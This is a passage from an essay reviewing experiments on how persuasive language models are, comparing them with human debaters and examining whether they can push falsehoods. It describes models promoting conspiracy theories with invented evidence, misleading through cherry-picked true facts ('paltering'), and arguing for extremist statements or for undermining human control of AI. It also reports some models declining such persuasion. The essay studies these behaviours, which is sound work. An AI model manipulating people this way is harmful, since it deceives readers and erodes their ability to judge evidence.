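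Claude also had instructions to explain what a donation would achieve, an approach that earlier research had found effective. The comparison is therefore between a model using a tested strategy and professional canvassers relying on their own experience, which is roughly the choice a charity would face.

Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, objects that the study overstates this result, since giving away part of a £1 bonus may reveal little about larger donations. The objection is fair, because people give away money they received a minute ago more easily than £10 a month from their bank account. When participants received a new £1 bonus about four and a half months later, neither Claude nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much they gave.

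### Would people do better in person?

These contests took place in writing, so typing speed limited the human persuaders. Hackenburg and colleagues also disabled copying and pasting, and kept human persuaders from typing until the other person had replied. A real campaigner could prepare answers and paste them in.

Speech would remove much of this handicap. At an ordinary pace of 150 words a minute, a debater would say almost 240 words in 95 seconds, over four times as many as the debaters typed. A model would have to speak at about the same pace for listeners to follow. If the advantage comes from the volume of text, it should shrink in spoken conversation.

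The text format may have hurt the canvassers most, because they had no practice conversations on the platform, whereas the tournament winners had held about 13 each. That could explain why the canvassers, despite 10,000 career conversations, were no more persuasive than the best survey workers. It is less clear that being seen and listening sympathetically would have helped them. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which video was only slightly more persuasive than text, and adding nonjudgmental listening to video conversations made no difference.

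The model's advantage depends on people reading replies of nearly 300 words, and someone who isn't being paid may stop after the first one. The human persuaders also faced paid participants, so payment doesn't in itself give the model an unfair advantage. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, calls persuasiveness the "easy" part and argues that getting someone's attention is difficult. A doorstep canvasser has at least some of a person's attention once they open the door.

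Linch guesses that current AI is somewhere between a median person and a median professional at persuasion, even after counting a covert experiment on Reddit in the models' favour. This estimate covers a much wider range of skills than a 14-minute chat does, including building relationships, negotiating and shaping what whole groups of people believe, so it is compatible with a model beating debaters in such a chat. The estimate also relies heavily on Linch's impression that AI persuasion has had little visible effect in the world so far.

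The experiments also tested only persuasion by strangers. Hackenburg and colleagues note that much persuasion by text happens between friends or between doctors and patients, and that these relationships can make a message unusually effective. A patient wary of a vaccine may ignore 37 accurate claims from an unknown writer but accept one sentence from a doctor who has treated the family for years.

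## What makes a model's counterargument persuasive?

Language models lost their lead over elite debaters when they had to write short replies at a human pace, so part of their advantage seems to come from how much they can write in a few minutes. Other possible causes are the model's size, its training, the facts it cites, what it knows about the reader, and what the reader believes about the writer. Researchers have tested most of these by changing one at a time.

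### Nineteen models and 707 issues

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reported the largest experiments of this kind. Across three experiments, 19 models argued for set positions on 707 political issues with 42,357 people in Britain. Many of them took part in more than one experiment, which brings the total number of participants across the three to 76,977.

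Participants could stop after two exchanges with the model, but the average conversation had seven and lasted nine minutes. Random assignment determined which model each participant talked to, what extra training it had, which instructions it followed and whether it had any information about the participant.

The average persuasive conversation moved opinions by about 9 points on a 0–100 scale, compared with no persuasive conversation. The table shows how much each change added.

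| Change | Compared with | Extra effect in points |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing each reply for its predicted persuasiveness, open-weight models | The same models without this step | 2.3 |
| Choosing each reply for its predicted persuasiveness, commercial models | The same models without this step | 0.6 |
| Instruction to use facts and evidence | Instruction to be as persuasive as possible | 2.3 |
| Conversation with GPT-4o | A 200-word message by GPT-4o | 2.9 |
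| Ten times as much computation in the first stage of training | Smaller models | 1.6 |
| Information about the participant | No such information | 0.4 |

The rows cover different sets of models, so the figures don't simply add up.

### Model size

Larger models have more parameters and are usually trained on more text. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion*, tested how a model's size affects its ability to persuade people with a single political message. They gave 25,982 Americans either no message or one message of 150 to 250 words on a policy issue, written by one of 24 models or a human researcher.

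A message from a model of average size moved opinions by 5.8 points. The estimated gain was 1.26 points for each unit of the natural logarithm of the number of parameters, so a model ten times as large gains

1.26 × ln(10) ≈ 1.26 × 2.30 ≈ 2.9 points.

Each further gain in persuasiveness requires a larger increase in model size. Going from 7 billion to 70 billion parameters adds 63 billion and gains 2.9 points, while the next 2.9 points require another 630 billion. This may overestimate the gains for the largest models, since the curve that fitted the data best predicts a gain of less than 1 point between 300 billion and 3 trillion parameters. Qwen1.5-7B, with only 7 billion parameters, was not detectably less persuasive than Claude 3 Opus or GPT-4 Turbo, the strongest commercial models in the test.

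Only one of the features the researchers measured predicted how persuasive a model was: whether its messages were legible, on topic and on the assigned side. Larger models didn't seem to be more persuasive because they wrote longer, simpler or more emotional messages. A very small model asked to argue against rent control might drift into a history of New York housing, or end up defending rent control. The largest models already had perfect scores for legibility, topic and side, so improving on these couldn't make them more persuasive. The researchers hadn't planned this analysis, and it doesn't prove that basic competence is why larger models were more persuasive.

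Size also helped in the conversations with British participants when Hackenburg and colleagues gave open-weight models the same training in conversation. Ten times the computation added 1.8 points. Among models that companies had trained in their own ways, they found no reliable relationship between size and persuasiveness. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved opinions by 11.8 points, more than GPT-4.5 (10.5) or Grok 3 (9.1), which were probably much larger. It also did better than the August 2024 version (8.6), which was probably the same size.

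In a direct comparison, the newer GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the older one. The researchers' curve predicts a gain of only 3.2 points from a hundred times as much computation. OpenAI's later post-training probably explains the improvement, but the company hasn't published enough about it to show which part made the model more persuasive. All these models are at least a year and a half old, so any prediction for today's much more capable ones is an extrapolation.

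### Training a model to persuade

Hackenburg and colleagues tried two kinds of training aimed at persuasion. In the first, a model learned to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from an earlier experiment. In the second, they trained a separate model to predict how much a reply would change someone's opinion. The persuading model then drafted several replies at each turn, and the participant saw only the one predicted to change their opinion most.

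Imitation added 0.3 points, which was indistinguishable from zero. Choosing among replies added 2.3 points to the open-weight models' 7.3, an increase of about a third, but only 0.6 points to the commercial models' 9.8, or about 6%. Commercial models may benefit less because their drafts are similar, which leaves little to choose between. The paper's abstract gives the gain from post-training as "as much as 51%", which is the upper end of a wide range.

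With this selection step, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters became about as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. A model of that size can run on a laptop, so a group without access to the largest models could still use a persuasive one.

In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026) had 835 Americans read texts on ten issues, such as statehood for Puerto Rico. Training an 8-billion-parameter model to imitate persuasive text made it 0.30 standard deviations more persuasive than an earlier version. Further training on pairs of stronger and weaker arguments had no detectable benefit.

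This result warrants caution. Dalmiere and colleagues didn't preregister the study. Contrary to most other research, they found that GPT-4's texts changed attitudes no more than neutral texts did, even though GPT-4 was instructed to persuade and given information about each reader. In a follow-up analysis in the same paper, they estimate that GPT-4's texts changed attitudes more than the neutral texts did at low, middle and high starting attitudes, which is hard to reconcile with nearly identical averages for the two kinds of text.

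If the gain is real, the two studies' results may differ because their models weren't equally persuasive to begin with. Hackenburg and colleagues' models could already hold a persuasive conversation before the extra training. The earlier version of the model in Dalmiere and colleagues' study was weak at persuasion, so it had more to learn from good examples.

### Facts and evidence

In their experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues gave each model one of eight instructions. One was simply to be as persuasive as possible. Six each described a particular strategy, and the last described all six and let the model choose.

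Suppose a participant opposes higher parking charges in the town centre. A model told to use information might cite traffic counts, the cost of maintaining a parking space and the results in other towns. Using moral reframing, it would appeal to a value the participant already holds, such as fairness to people who can't afford a car. Using deep canvassing, it would ask how the participant gets into town and listen to the answer before arguing.

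The instruction to use information worked best, moving opinions by 10.6 points, 27% more than the 8.3 points for the plain instruction. Moral reframing and deep canvassing did worse than the plain instruction. The researchers point out that these methods may still work well when people use them, because a participant may not believe that a model cares about details of their life, such as how they get into town.

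Hackenburg and colleagues counted the checkable claims in more than 91,000 conversations, a measure they call information density. Strategies that produced more claims persuaded more, by about 0.3 points for each extra claim. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation when told to use information and fewer than 10 otherwise.

The evidence-free version tested in *Just the Facts* supports the same conclusion, because it had much less effect on conspiracy beliefs. Costello and colleagues found that the model made fewer than one specific factual claim per conversation in that version, compared with about 13 in the others. Instead, it used stories and analogies, or asked believers in a 9/11 theory to think of the victims and the firefighters.

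Two other changes made no detectable difference. In one, the researchers told the model to inform people rather than persuade them. It put much less effort into building rapport, but belief still fell by 11.6 points, about as much as in the standard version. In the other, they presented the conversation to participants as a debate. These comparisons could reliably detect only differences of at least 6 or 7 points, so friendliness could still have a small effect.

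The most informative version told the model to be brief. It wrote 588 words per conversation instead of 1,226, and made 17.7 factual claims instead of 26.2. If each claim were worth 0.3 points here too, the loss of 8.5 claims should have cost

8.5 × 0.3 ≈ 2.6 points.

Instead, the shorter conversations lowered belief by an estimated 2.7 points more than the standard ones, with a margin of error from 1.5 points less to 6.9 points more. A loss of 2.6 points is just outside that range. The comparison is rough, because the two teams counted claims differently and a conspiracy theory isn't a policy opinion. But it suggests that some claims persuade more than others. Someone who thinks the moon landing was staged because the flag seems to wave needs to hear about the rod along its top edge, and ten more facts about Apollo may add little.

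The confidence a model expresses could also matter. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) found that detailed answers expressing moderate confidence were associated with the largest changes in belief. Highly confident answers produced fewer complete reversals of opinion.

### More claims, more errors

Hackenburg and colleagues used a version of GPT-4o with web search to rate the accuracy of 466,769 of the claims from 0 (completely inaccurate) to 100 (completely accurate). On a sample of claims, its ratings correlated strongly with those of professional fact-checkers (0.84). The researchers counted a claim as accurate if it scored above 50, and 81% did.

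Settings that made models more persuasive usually made them less accurate. These are the shares of accurate claims with and without the instruction to use information:

| Model | Other instructions | Instruction to use information |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, March 2025 | 78% | 62% |
| GPT-4.5, second experiment | 70% | 56% |
| GPT-4.5, third experiment | 82% | 72% |

Training showed the same pattern. Choosing replies for their predicted persuasiveness lowered the share of accurate claims by 2 percentage points among open-weight models. The newer GPT-4o was much more persuasive than the older one, but its share of accurate claims was about 13 points lower. Training models to imitate successful conversations made them 5 points more accurate but no more persuasive.

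The false claims do not appear to have made the models more persuasive, even though an invented statistic can fit an argument better than a real one. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model, Llama 3.1 405B, to make up information, its persuasive effect was 0.7 points smaller than with the ordinary information instruction, a difference that could be due to chance. Across all settings, models that made more false claims were no more persuasive than others that made the same total number of claims.

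The errors therefore look like a by-product of supplying so many facts. A model that has to produce 25 facts about parking charges may run out of reliable ones and fill in the rest with guesses. But the test with Llama was weak, because the instruction to invent things raised the model's share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. More false claims, or more convincing ones, might have made it more or less persuasive.

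Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated the effect of combining the most persuasive model, training, instructions and personal information. They used a statistical model to pick the 500 conversations with the most promising settings. These conversations moved opinions by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.1 points among people who had disagreed at the start. They averaged 22.5 claims, 30% of them inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims and 16% across all conversations. That is roughly seven inaccurate claims per conversation instead of one, although the models mostly had no instruction to deceive anyone.

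### One message or a conversation?

In a conversation, a model can answer objections, but it can also write more. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, a 200-word message from GPT-4o moved opinions by 6.1 points, and a conversation with it moved them 2.9 points more than the message did. For GPT-4.5, the message moved opinions by 6.9 points and the conversation by 3.6 points more.

The advantage of about 3 points in *Just the Facts* is consistent with these figures, though less certain. Participants in that study had already written down why they believed the theory, which helped the single message because the model could answer those reasons immediately.

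A third study found no benefit from conversation. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4's arguments about immigration or teachers' political views in the classroom on 3,681 Americans. Some read a message, and others had a six-turn conversation in which the model argued directly. Both changed attitudes by roughly the same amount. The conversations lasted a few minutes at most, compared with nine minutes in the British experiments, so the model had less time to supply new material.

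Argyle and colleagues also tried a gentler kind of conversation, modelled on an interviewing method that therapists use. The model offered no arguments and asked questions to help people find their own reasons to change their minds. This was often the least effective approach, and on immigration it had no detectable effect. Persuading people through conversation seems to require the model to contribute something, not just make them think harder about a subject.

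### Fitting the argument to the reader

Personalisation looked powerful in early studies. In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024) had versions of GPT-3 and ChatGPT write texts for particular kinds of people. A typical prompt was "Write an iPhone ad for someone who is extraverted and enthusiastic". The more extraverted participants were, the more they preferred this advertisement to one written for someone reserved and quiet. The same pattern held for openness and conscientiousness, but not for agreeableness. Telling people that an AI had tailored the advertisements made no detectable difference.

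Argyle and colleagues found that tailoring a message to its reader did not make it more persuasive. One group in their experiments read a generic message against their opinion, and another read a message that GPT-4 had adapted to their personal traits and beliefs. Most versions changed attitudes by 2.5 to 4 points. The experiments were large enough to detect a difference of about 2 points between the tailored and generic messages.

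The two studies measured different things and used different comparisons. In the iPhone experiments by Matz and colleagues, an extravert who preferred the lively advertisement to the quiet one may have been no more inclined to buy an iPhone than before. Argyle and colleagues asked people to give up part of a political opinion, which is harder than choosing between two advertisements. The iPhone experiments also compared an advertisement matched to the reader's personality with one written for the opposite personality. A generic advertisement might have done almost as well as the matched one.

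The texts in Argyle and colleagues' study suggest a further explanation. GPT-4 mostly kept the same argument and changed how it was presented to each reader. When GPT-4o summarised the main argument of each text in one sentence, the summaries of tailored and generic messages were very similar. For example, a retired nurse and a young builder might both read that immigrants fill vacant jobs, with hospitals as the nurse's example and building sites as the builder's.

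The British experiments were large enough to measure a small benefit from personal information, which added 0.4 points (uncertainty range 0.2 to 0.6) to an effect of 8.5 points. Hackenburg and colleagues tried putting the information in the model's instructions, using it in training and using it to choose among the model's replies, and no method added more than 1 point. Argyle and colleagues could not have detected such a small gain, so the two results are compatible.

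Some of the models in the British experiments were also given the reason a participant had stated for their opinion. This might be more useful than the participant's age, but participants could also give their reasons during the conversation. For example, someone talking to a model that started with no information about them could say by the second message that they opposed parking charges because of an elderly parent in the town centre.

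The choice of belief to attack makes a clearer difference. In *When Information Affects Attitudes*, counterarguments changed attitudes more when they targeted a central belief. The researchers suggest this explains why fact-checks reliably change beliefs but hardly affect attitudes. Suppose someone opposes nuclear power because of the waste. A fact-check may convince them that accidents are rare, but they will still oppose nuclear power.

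This kind of fit depends little on personality or demographics. Two people with the same age, politics and job can oppose nuclear power for different reasons, and a profile of either person would not show which reason matters to that person.

### What the reader thinks of the writer

Readers may also trust an AI either more or less than a person. Stanford University (2025) describes research by Tormala and Lu in which people were more receptive to a message against their own view if they thought an AI had written it. The participants considered an AI better informed, less biased and less intent on persuading them.

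Counterarguments seem to persuade conspiracy believers about equally well whether they think the source is an AI or a human expert. In *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, researchers told some of the 955 participants that they would talk with an AI and others that they would talk with an expert. GPT-4o wrote the replies in both cases. Belief in conspiracy theories fell by about 10 points, and belief in other claims that experts reject, such as pseudoscience, fell by about 5. Neither drop depended detectably on what participants had been told. In the group that expected an expert, 45% later wrote about their partner as a person and 21% suspected it was an AI. Excluding those who suspected an AI didn't change the result.

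*From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) reports the opposite for everyday opinions, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. A model wrote every reply, but some participants thought they were talking with an AI and others thought they were talking with another participant. Those who thought it was an AI argued back less and were more open to its position. In pilot studies, people said there is little point in trying to change an AI's opinion because it has no real opinion or has a fixed one.

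These results may be compatible, because the human label meant an expert in one study and a fellow participant in the other. People may defer to an expert about as much as to an AI, and to a fellow participant much less. The topics also differed. GPT-4o could cite evidence against a conspiracy theory, and good evidence may persuade people whoever seems to provide it. There is less decisive evidence about when to go for a run, so the reader's attitude to the other side may matter more.

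Warning people that a model is politically biased can make them argue back more. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) recruited 2,144 Americans who held a view that most academic economists reject, such as that rent control is beneficial. GPT-4.1 tried to change their minds in three rounds of conversation. Some participants first read a warning that the model's training data favoured sources on the other side of politics. The stronger version of this warning added a photograph of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, with a politician from the party they opposed.

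Without a warning, agreement with the mistaken view fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. After the stronger warning it fell by 0.86, so the warning removed

(1.20 − 0.86) / 1.20 ≈ 28%

of the change. Among people who had agreed strongly, 34% reversed their view without a warning and 22% after the stronger one. The milder warning removed 23% of the change, and the researchers found no clear difference between Democrats and Republicans.

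The 28% may understate how much the warning reduced the persuasive effect. DiGiuseppe and Robison selected people because they held the view, and had no comparison group that skipped the conversation, so some of the 1.20 points could be ordinary drift between the two ratings. If drift accounted for 0.2 points in every group, the warning would have removed 0.34 of the remaining 1.00 point, or 34%, which still leaves most of the effect.

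People who had seen the stronger warning wrote more and challenged the model more often. Together with Tomaino's studies, this suggests that counterarguments persuade less when people answer them. But no one in these experiments was told to argue or to stay quiet, so people may instead have argued because the model hadn't convinced them.

### Causes and correlates

The most popular explanation, that models persuade by supplying many facts, has the same problem. Experiments with random assignment show that telling a model to use facts makes it more persuasive, and that forbidding them makes it much less so. They don't establish that the number of facts causes the difference, because an instruction to use information can also change a model's tone, the length of its replies and the sources it names, and any of these could contribute to the effect.

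Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that information density accounts for 44% of the differences in persuasive effect between their settings, and 75% among commercial models. These figures measure correlation, so they don't show how much persuasion would fall if a model left out half its claims and changed nothing else. *Just the Facts* came closer to testing that with its brief conversations, and found no detectable loss of persuasion.

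Costello and colleagues also had a language model rate the first reply in each conversation for 16 strategies, which the researchers combined into five groups. Replies that relied more on evidence and rebuttal were associated with larger falls in belief, by 4.9 points for each standard deviation, as were replies that cited experts and credible sources more, by 3.2 points. Rapport, stories and appeals to empathy had no clear relationship with the change in belief. The strategies may not have caused the larger falls, because some conspiracy theories are easier to refute than others. A model will find more evidence against those theories, and people might give them up more readily whichever strategy it uses.

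Readers' own explanations fit the same pattern. Participants who lowered their rating mostly credited the facts and logic, and how well these addressed their own claims. Stanford University reports that readers who didn't know who had written a set of political messages praised the models' texts for logical reasoning and clear facts, and the human texts for stories and personal experience. People don't always know why they changed their minds, though, and it is more flattering to credit good evidence than to admit being tired of arguing.

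The evidence on differences between readers is also correlational. In one of the original conspiracy experiments, people's beliefs moved 3.7 points further for each standard deviation increase in their stated willingness to revise their beliefs. But they reported this willingness about 12 days after the conversation, and people who have just changed their minds may describe themselves as more open-minded. The evidence linking social signals, such as conveying knowledge, to successful replies on ChangeMyView is also observational.

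The causes with the best experimental support are using evidence, choosing replies for their predicted effect, and addressing a belief that matters to the reader. Holding a conversation and using a larger model usually help too, but less reliably. Personal data helps slightly, and a warning of political bias reduces persuasion without eliminating it. To test whether the amount of evidence itself matters, researchers would have to vary only the number of relevant facts that are new to the reader, keeping the model, tone and length the same.

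## Do counterarguments work as well for falsehoods as for truths?

The 2024 debunking results encouraged the hope that a model that persuades with evidence would be better at spreading truth than falsehood. The argument is that people change their minds when they get evidence that bears on their reasons, and true claims usually have more good evidence behind them than false ones. In an article by MIT Sloan, Gordon Pennycook said that evidence matters much more than researchers had thought, provided that it relates to what people actually believe. David Rand told The Wall Street Journal that conspiracy theories are especially vulnerable to evidence because most of them don't make much sense. *Generative AI as a tool for truth* (Bonnefon and Bago, 2024), a commentary published with the study in *Science*, concluded that good enough evidence can counter even entrenched views.

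The argument has a gap because readers respond to what looks like evidence, and few people check a figure in the middle of a conversation. The 2024 experiments couldn't reveal this gap because the model only argued against conspiracy theories. According to MIT Sloan, the researchers warned that the same technology might persuade people to believe such theories.

### Arguing for and against the same theory

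Costello, Pelrine and colleagues tested this in *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), which they later retitled *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. In four experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it between 25 and 75 out of 100. The model was randomly assigned to argue for or against the theory. Its instructions were the same in both cases except for the side it had to argue, and in three of the experiments they allowed it to invent evidence.

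One experiment used OpenAI's standard version of GPT-4o, and another used a version retrained to refuse as little as possible. Neither version was detectably better at lowering belief than at raising it. The paper's figures imply that arguing for the theory raised belief by roughly 12 to 14 points.

A later experiment used newer models. These are the results for the three that usually followed their instructions:

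| Model | Rise in belief when arguing for the theory | Fall in belief when arguing against it | False claims when arguing for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 points | 17.1 points | 41% |
| Grok 4 | 20.9 points | 18.5 points | 82% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 points | 25.3 points | 89% |

Of the three models, Claude made the fewest false claims and raised belief the most, so a model can apparently mislead people without making a high proportion of false claims. This is only weak evidence, because there are just three models and they also differ in other ways.

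None of these experiments had a control group that skipped the persuasion, so ordinary drift between the two ratings could distort every figure in the table. Comparing the two randomly assigned groups avoids this problem. For Claude, giving the model opposite instructions moved similar people 40.3 points apart (23.2 + 17.1).

Some evidence did support the hopeful argument. Very large changes of mind, such as shifts of 40 points or more, were more common when the model argued against the theory.

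Participants didn't seem to think less of the model for misleading them. They rated the model that promoted the theory as more informative and more collaborative than the one that debunked it, and their trust in AI rose more. However, in a pooled analysis in the same paper, limited to conversations in which the model followed its instructions, participants rated the debunking model slightly higher, including by 0.09 SD on trust. The preference for the misleading model may therefore not be reliable, but even the pooled result suggests that misleading people reduced their trust very little.

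### When the reader already knows the answer

Everyone in those experiments started out unsure, and unsure people may have little knowledge to test an argument against. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, studied questions with definite answers, mostly about physics, probability and logic. Participants answered 30 questions and stated how confident they were in each answer. They then discussed five of them with an adviser, usually GPT-4.5 or GPT-5, instructed to argue for a particular answer, right or wrong.

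When the model disagreed with a participant's first answer, it won them over 81% of the time if it was arguing for the truth and 71% of the time if it wasn't. That advantage depended heavily on confidence, as these estimates from 677 conversations show:

| Participant's initial confidence | Wrong participants who accepted the right answer | Right participants who accepted a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
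| 50% | 83% | 82% |
| 90% | 77% | 60% |

Counterarguments for true answers succeeded almost exactly as often as those for false answers when people were only half sure, but about 17 percentage points more often when people were nearly certain. Almost all of that difference arose because people who were confident and right were harder to persuade. They probably knew why their answer was right and could compare the model's argument with that reason. Even so, the model persuaded an estimated 60% of them to abandon the right answer.

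Some false positions are also hard to defend. One question was about when a sourdough starter that doubles every day for ten days reaches half its final size. The correct answer is day 9, but in some conversations the model had to argue for day 5. It gave up that position in 54% of them, because a starter at half size on day 5 would reach full size on day 6. Across all questions, models conceded in 8% of conversations when they had to defend a wrong answer, and only once in 1,467 conversations when they had to defend a right one.

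These concessions account for part of truth's advantage. After Jones and colleagues removed them from the pooled data, the overall advantage fell just short of statistical significance, though the pattern with confidence became slightly stronger.

The content of the arguments seems to matter too. In one experiment, some participants received only a one-line hint giving the supposed answer. Without feedback on whether earlier advice had been correct, they followed 25% of true hints and 32% of false ones. In conversations, also without feedback, participants accepted 81% of true answers and 48% of false ones. Giving reasons therefore increased acceptance of true answers more than acceptance of false ones, much as the hopeful argument predicts, at least on questions where participants felt confident.

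Costello, Pelrine and colleagues found no consistent advantage for truth, possibly because they had selected people who were unsure of the theory. Jones and colleagues' estimates show almost no advantage among such people. In Liu and colleagues' paid quiz, Claude's deceptive arguments also moved people at least as far as its honest ones.

### Do invented statistics help?

A model that is allowed to lie can invent statistics to support its case. In *Tailored Truths*, Timm, Talele and Haimes (2025) had GPT-4o-mini debate people on subjects such as genetic modification and space tourism. In one version, the model could make up realistic statistics, with sources. In another, it used the person's demographics and personality. A mixed version combined the two, and several copies of the model planned each reply in a private discussion.

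The mixed version had a 51% chance of moving people towards its side, compared with 32% for a short human-written text. In one of these debates, the model cited a study in which 62% of social media users believed that moderation leads to healthier discourse. The participant could not quickly check whether that study existed.

The difference between 51% and 32% doesn't show that invented statistics persuade people, because the mixed version also used personal information, planned its replies and answered objections over three rounds. The human text had none of these features. The sample was also only 33 people, each going through every condition once, so a difference of 19 percentage points amounts to about six people. The much larger test by Hackenburg and colleagues found no detectable gain from fabrication.

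### Misleading people with true statements

Cherry-picking can mislead without a single false statement. A model arguing that NASA staged the moon landings, for example, could truthfully say that NASA lost the original recordings of the Apollo 11 moonwalk, that the United States badly wanted to beat the Soviet Union, and that nobody has walked on the moon since 1972. It would leave out that copies of the broadcast survive, that laboratories in several countries have examined the moon rocks, and that observatories still bounce lasers off reflectors the astronauts left behind.

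A reader can reason correctly from the three statements and still go wrong. Say that the reader starts with a 20% belief in the hoax, or odds of 1 to 4, and thinks each fact is twice as likely if NASA staged the landings. If the facts are independent, the odds become

(1/4) × 2 × 2 × 2 = 2,

or 2 to 1, which is a belief of about 67%. Three facts of equal strength on the other side would halve the odds three times and bring the belief back to 20%. The reader's mistake is to treat the model's selection as a fair sample of the evidence.

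Costello, Pelrine and colleagues tested whether requiring accuracy prevents this. They repeated their experiment with 818 people and standard GPT-4o, but removed its permission to invent evidence and told it to always use accurate and truthful arguments. The model raised belief in the conspiracy theory by only 4.55 points on average, about a third of the earlier effect. It was as good at debunking as before.

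In about 15% of the conversations in which the model had instructions to promote the theory, it didn't do so. Often it began with accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory. Belief fell by 14.4 points in those conversations, which pulled the average down. The conversations in which the model did promote the theory must therefore have raised belief by about

(4.55 + 0.148 × 14.4) / 0.852 ≈ 7.8 points.

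This agrees with the researchers' estimate that such conversations kept 64% of their effect under the rule. The rule therefore worked partly by making the model change sides and partly by weakening its case, but much of the misleading effect remained. The experiment wasn't preregistered, and its participants were about 11 years younger on average than those in the earlier experiments, so the comparison is less secure than if people had been randomly assigned to a model with or without the rule.

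Most of the model's claims were accurate even when it was free to lie. With the retrained GPT-4o, about 27% of the claims supporting the theory were rated false, compared with 12% of the claims against it. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues found that even in the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, belief in the theory rose by 10.7 and 11.5 points in the two experiments without the accuracy rule, and by 5.1 points in the one with it.

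The researchers call this use of true statements paltering. It is hard to catch because a fact-checker normally checks one claim at a time, and each claim about Apollo would pass. To detect it, the fact-checker would have to know which facts the model left out and judge how much they matter.

People find it difficult to judge whether a statement is misleading. Two researchers in Jones and colleagues' study independently labelled a sample of conversations. Their chance-corrected agreement on which ones contained misleading statements was only 0.36, compared with at least 0.48 for every other category. A rule such as "don't leave out facts that would change the reader's mind" would cover the Apollo argument, but a company training a model to follow it would need people or another program to apply it consistently.

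In that study, only 51 of 3,563 conversations (1.4%) contained misleading statements without any false ones. However, the persuaders were free to lie, so the figure is weak evidence of how often a model would mislead by selecting true facts if it couldn't lie.

### Will a model argue for a falsehood at all?

A model that declines to argue for a false claim can't persuade anyone of it. Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2025), in *It's the Thought that Counts*, measured how often models try to persuade when told to. They wrote 600 statements, ranging from harmless opinions to conspiracy theories and calls for violence, and told each model to persuade a user to accept them. GPT-4o played the user and judged whether each reply tried to persuade. Its judgments matched those of human raters 84% of the time.

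Every model argued for the harmless statements, and most argued for the conspiracy theories too, though OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 3.1 8B refused some of them. GPT-4o also tried to persuade the user of 59 of 100 statements that almost anyone would consider harmful, such as encouragement to join a terrorist group. When Kowal and colleagues asked it for direct help with the same acts, it refused every time. Its developers had apparently trained it to recognise requests for help with a crime, but not requests to persuade someone else to commit one.

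Some newer models refuse much more often. Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, found that GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 almost never argued for the extreme statements. Gemini 3 Pro argued for about 90% of them when set to reason briefly and about 25% when set to reason at length, compared with 35% for the older Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Models refused less often when asked to argue for conspiracy theories or for undermining human control of AI. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 refused 15% to 20% of the time, while earlier models almost never did. In a small replication, Begmuratov (2026) found that four open-weight models argued for conspiracy theories in 85% to 100% of cases.

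In experiments by Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, GPT-5.2 promoted a conspiracy theory in only 21% of the conversations where it was told to do so. It argued against the theory in 62.5% and refused in about 16%. As a result, belief in the theory fell by 14 points among the people it was supposed to convince. Claude Opus 4.6, given the same instructions, promoted the theory 97% of the time.

OpenAI may have changed something between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, but the two tests also used different instructions. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues openly invited the model to invent evidence, which may have made the request easier to recognise as harmful. A campaign could leave that invitation out. Refusal rates also rose and fell so much between versions that they are a poor guide to models released since.

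### A fact-checker that makes mistakes

People can also end up with false beliefs when everyone involved is trying to inform them. *Beyond Detection* (Han, Ma and colleagues, 2026) presents ED2D, a system that checks news claims by staging a debate. One team of AI agents argues that the claim is true and another that it is false, using evidence from sources such as Wikipedia. A panel of AI judges scores the debate and gives a verdict, and the system shows the reader the arguments behind it. One claim it checked was that flushing a toilet with the lid open releases germs into the air.

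Han and colleagues tested ED2D on 448 claims that editors at the fact-checking site Snopes had assessed. It judged 78% of them correctly. The researchers then showed 100 people some of the claims ED2D had judged correctly, and another 100 people some of the claims it had got wrong. The table gives the share of correct answers about false claims.

| What readers saw | ED2D was right | ED2D was wrong |
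|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 63.6% | 59.6% |
| ED2D's verdict and debate | 80.4% | 42.0% |
| The Snopes article | 85.6% | 81.2% |
| Both | 88.0% | 68.0% |

ED2D's explanations raised readers' accuracy by 16.8 percentage points when ED2D was right and lowered it by 17.6 points when it was wrong. Adding a wrong explanation to a correct article by professional editors reduced accuracy from 81.2% to 68.0%. Readers knew that some explanations might come from an AI and be unreliable, and they earned a bonus for correct answers.

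Each condition had only 25 people, so the exact figures are uncertain. But the near symmetry fits the results for conspiracy theories, where the model was about as persuasive arguing for them as against them.

A system that is usually right can still do more good than harm. ED2D judged 203 of the 252 false claims correctly, or 81%. If the experiment's claims were typical, a reader who saw ED2D's verdict on every false claim would gain about

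0.81 × 16.8 − 0.19 × 17.6 ≈ 10 percentage points

in accuracy. That average is little comfort to someone who reads a mistaken verdict about a medicine they are taking.

Ordinary chatbots can also mislead people without anyone planning it. FitzGerald, a researcher at Queensland University of Technology, describes tests in which many chatbots kept talking when a user raised dangerous conspiracy theories, and some encouraged the user.

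### Rules, corrections and readers

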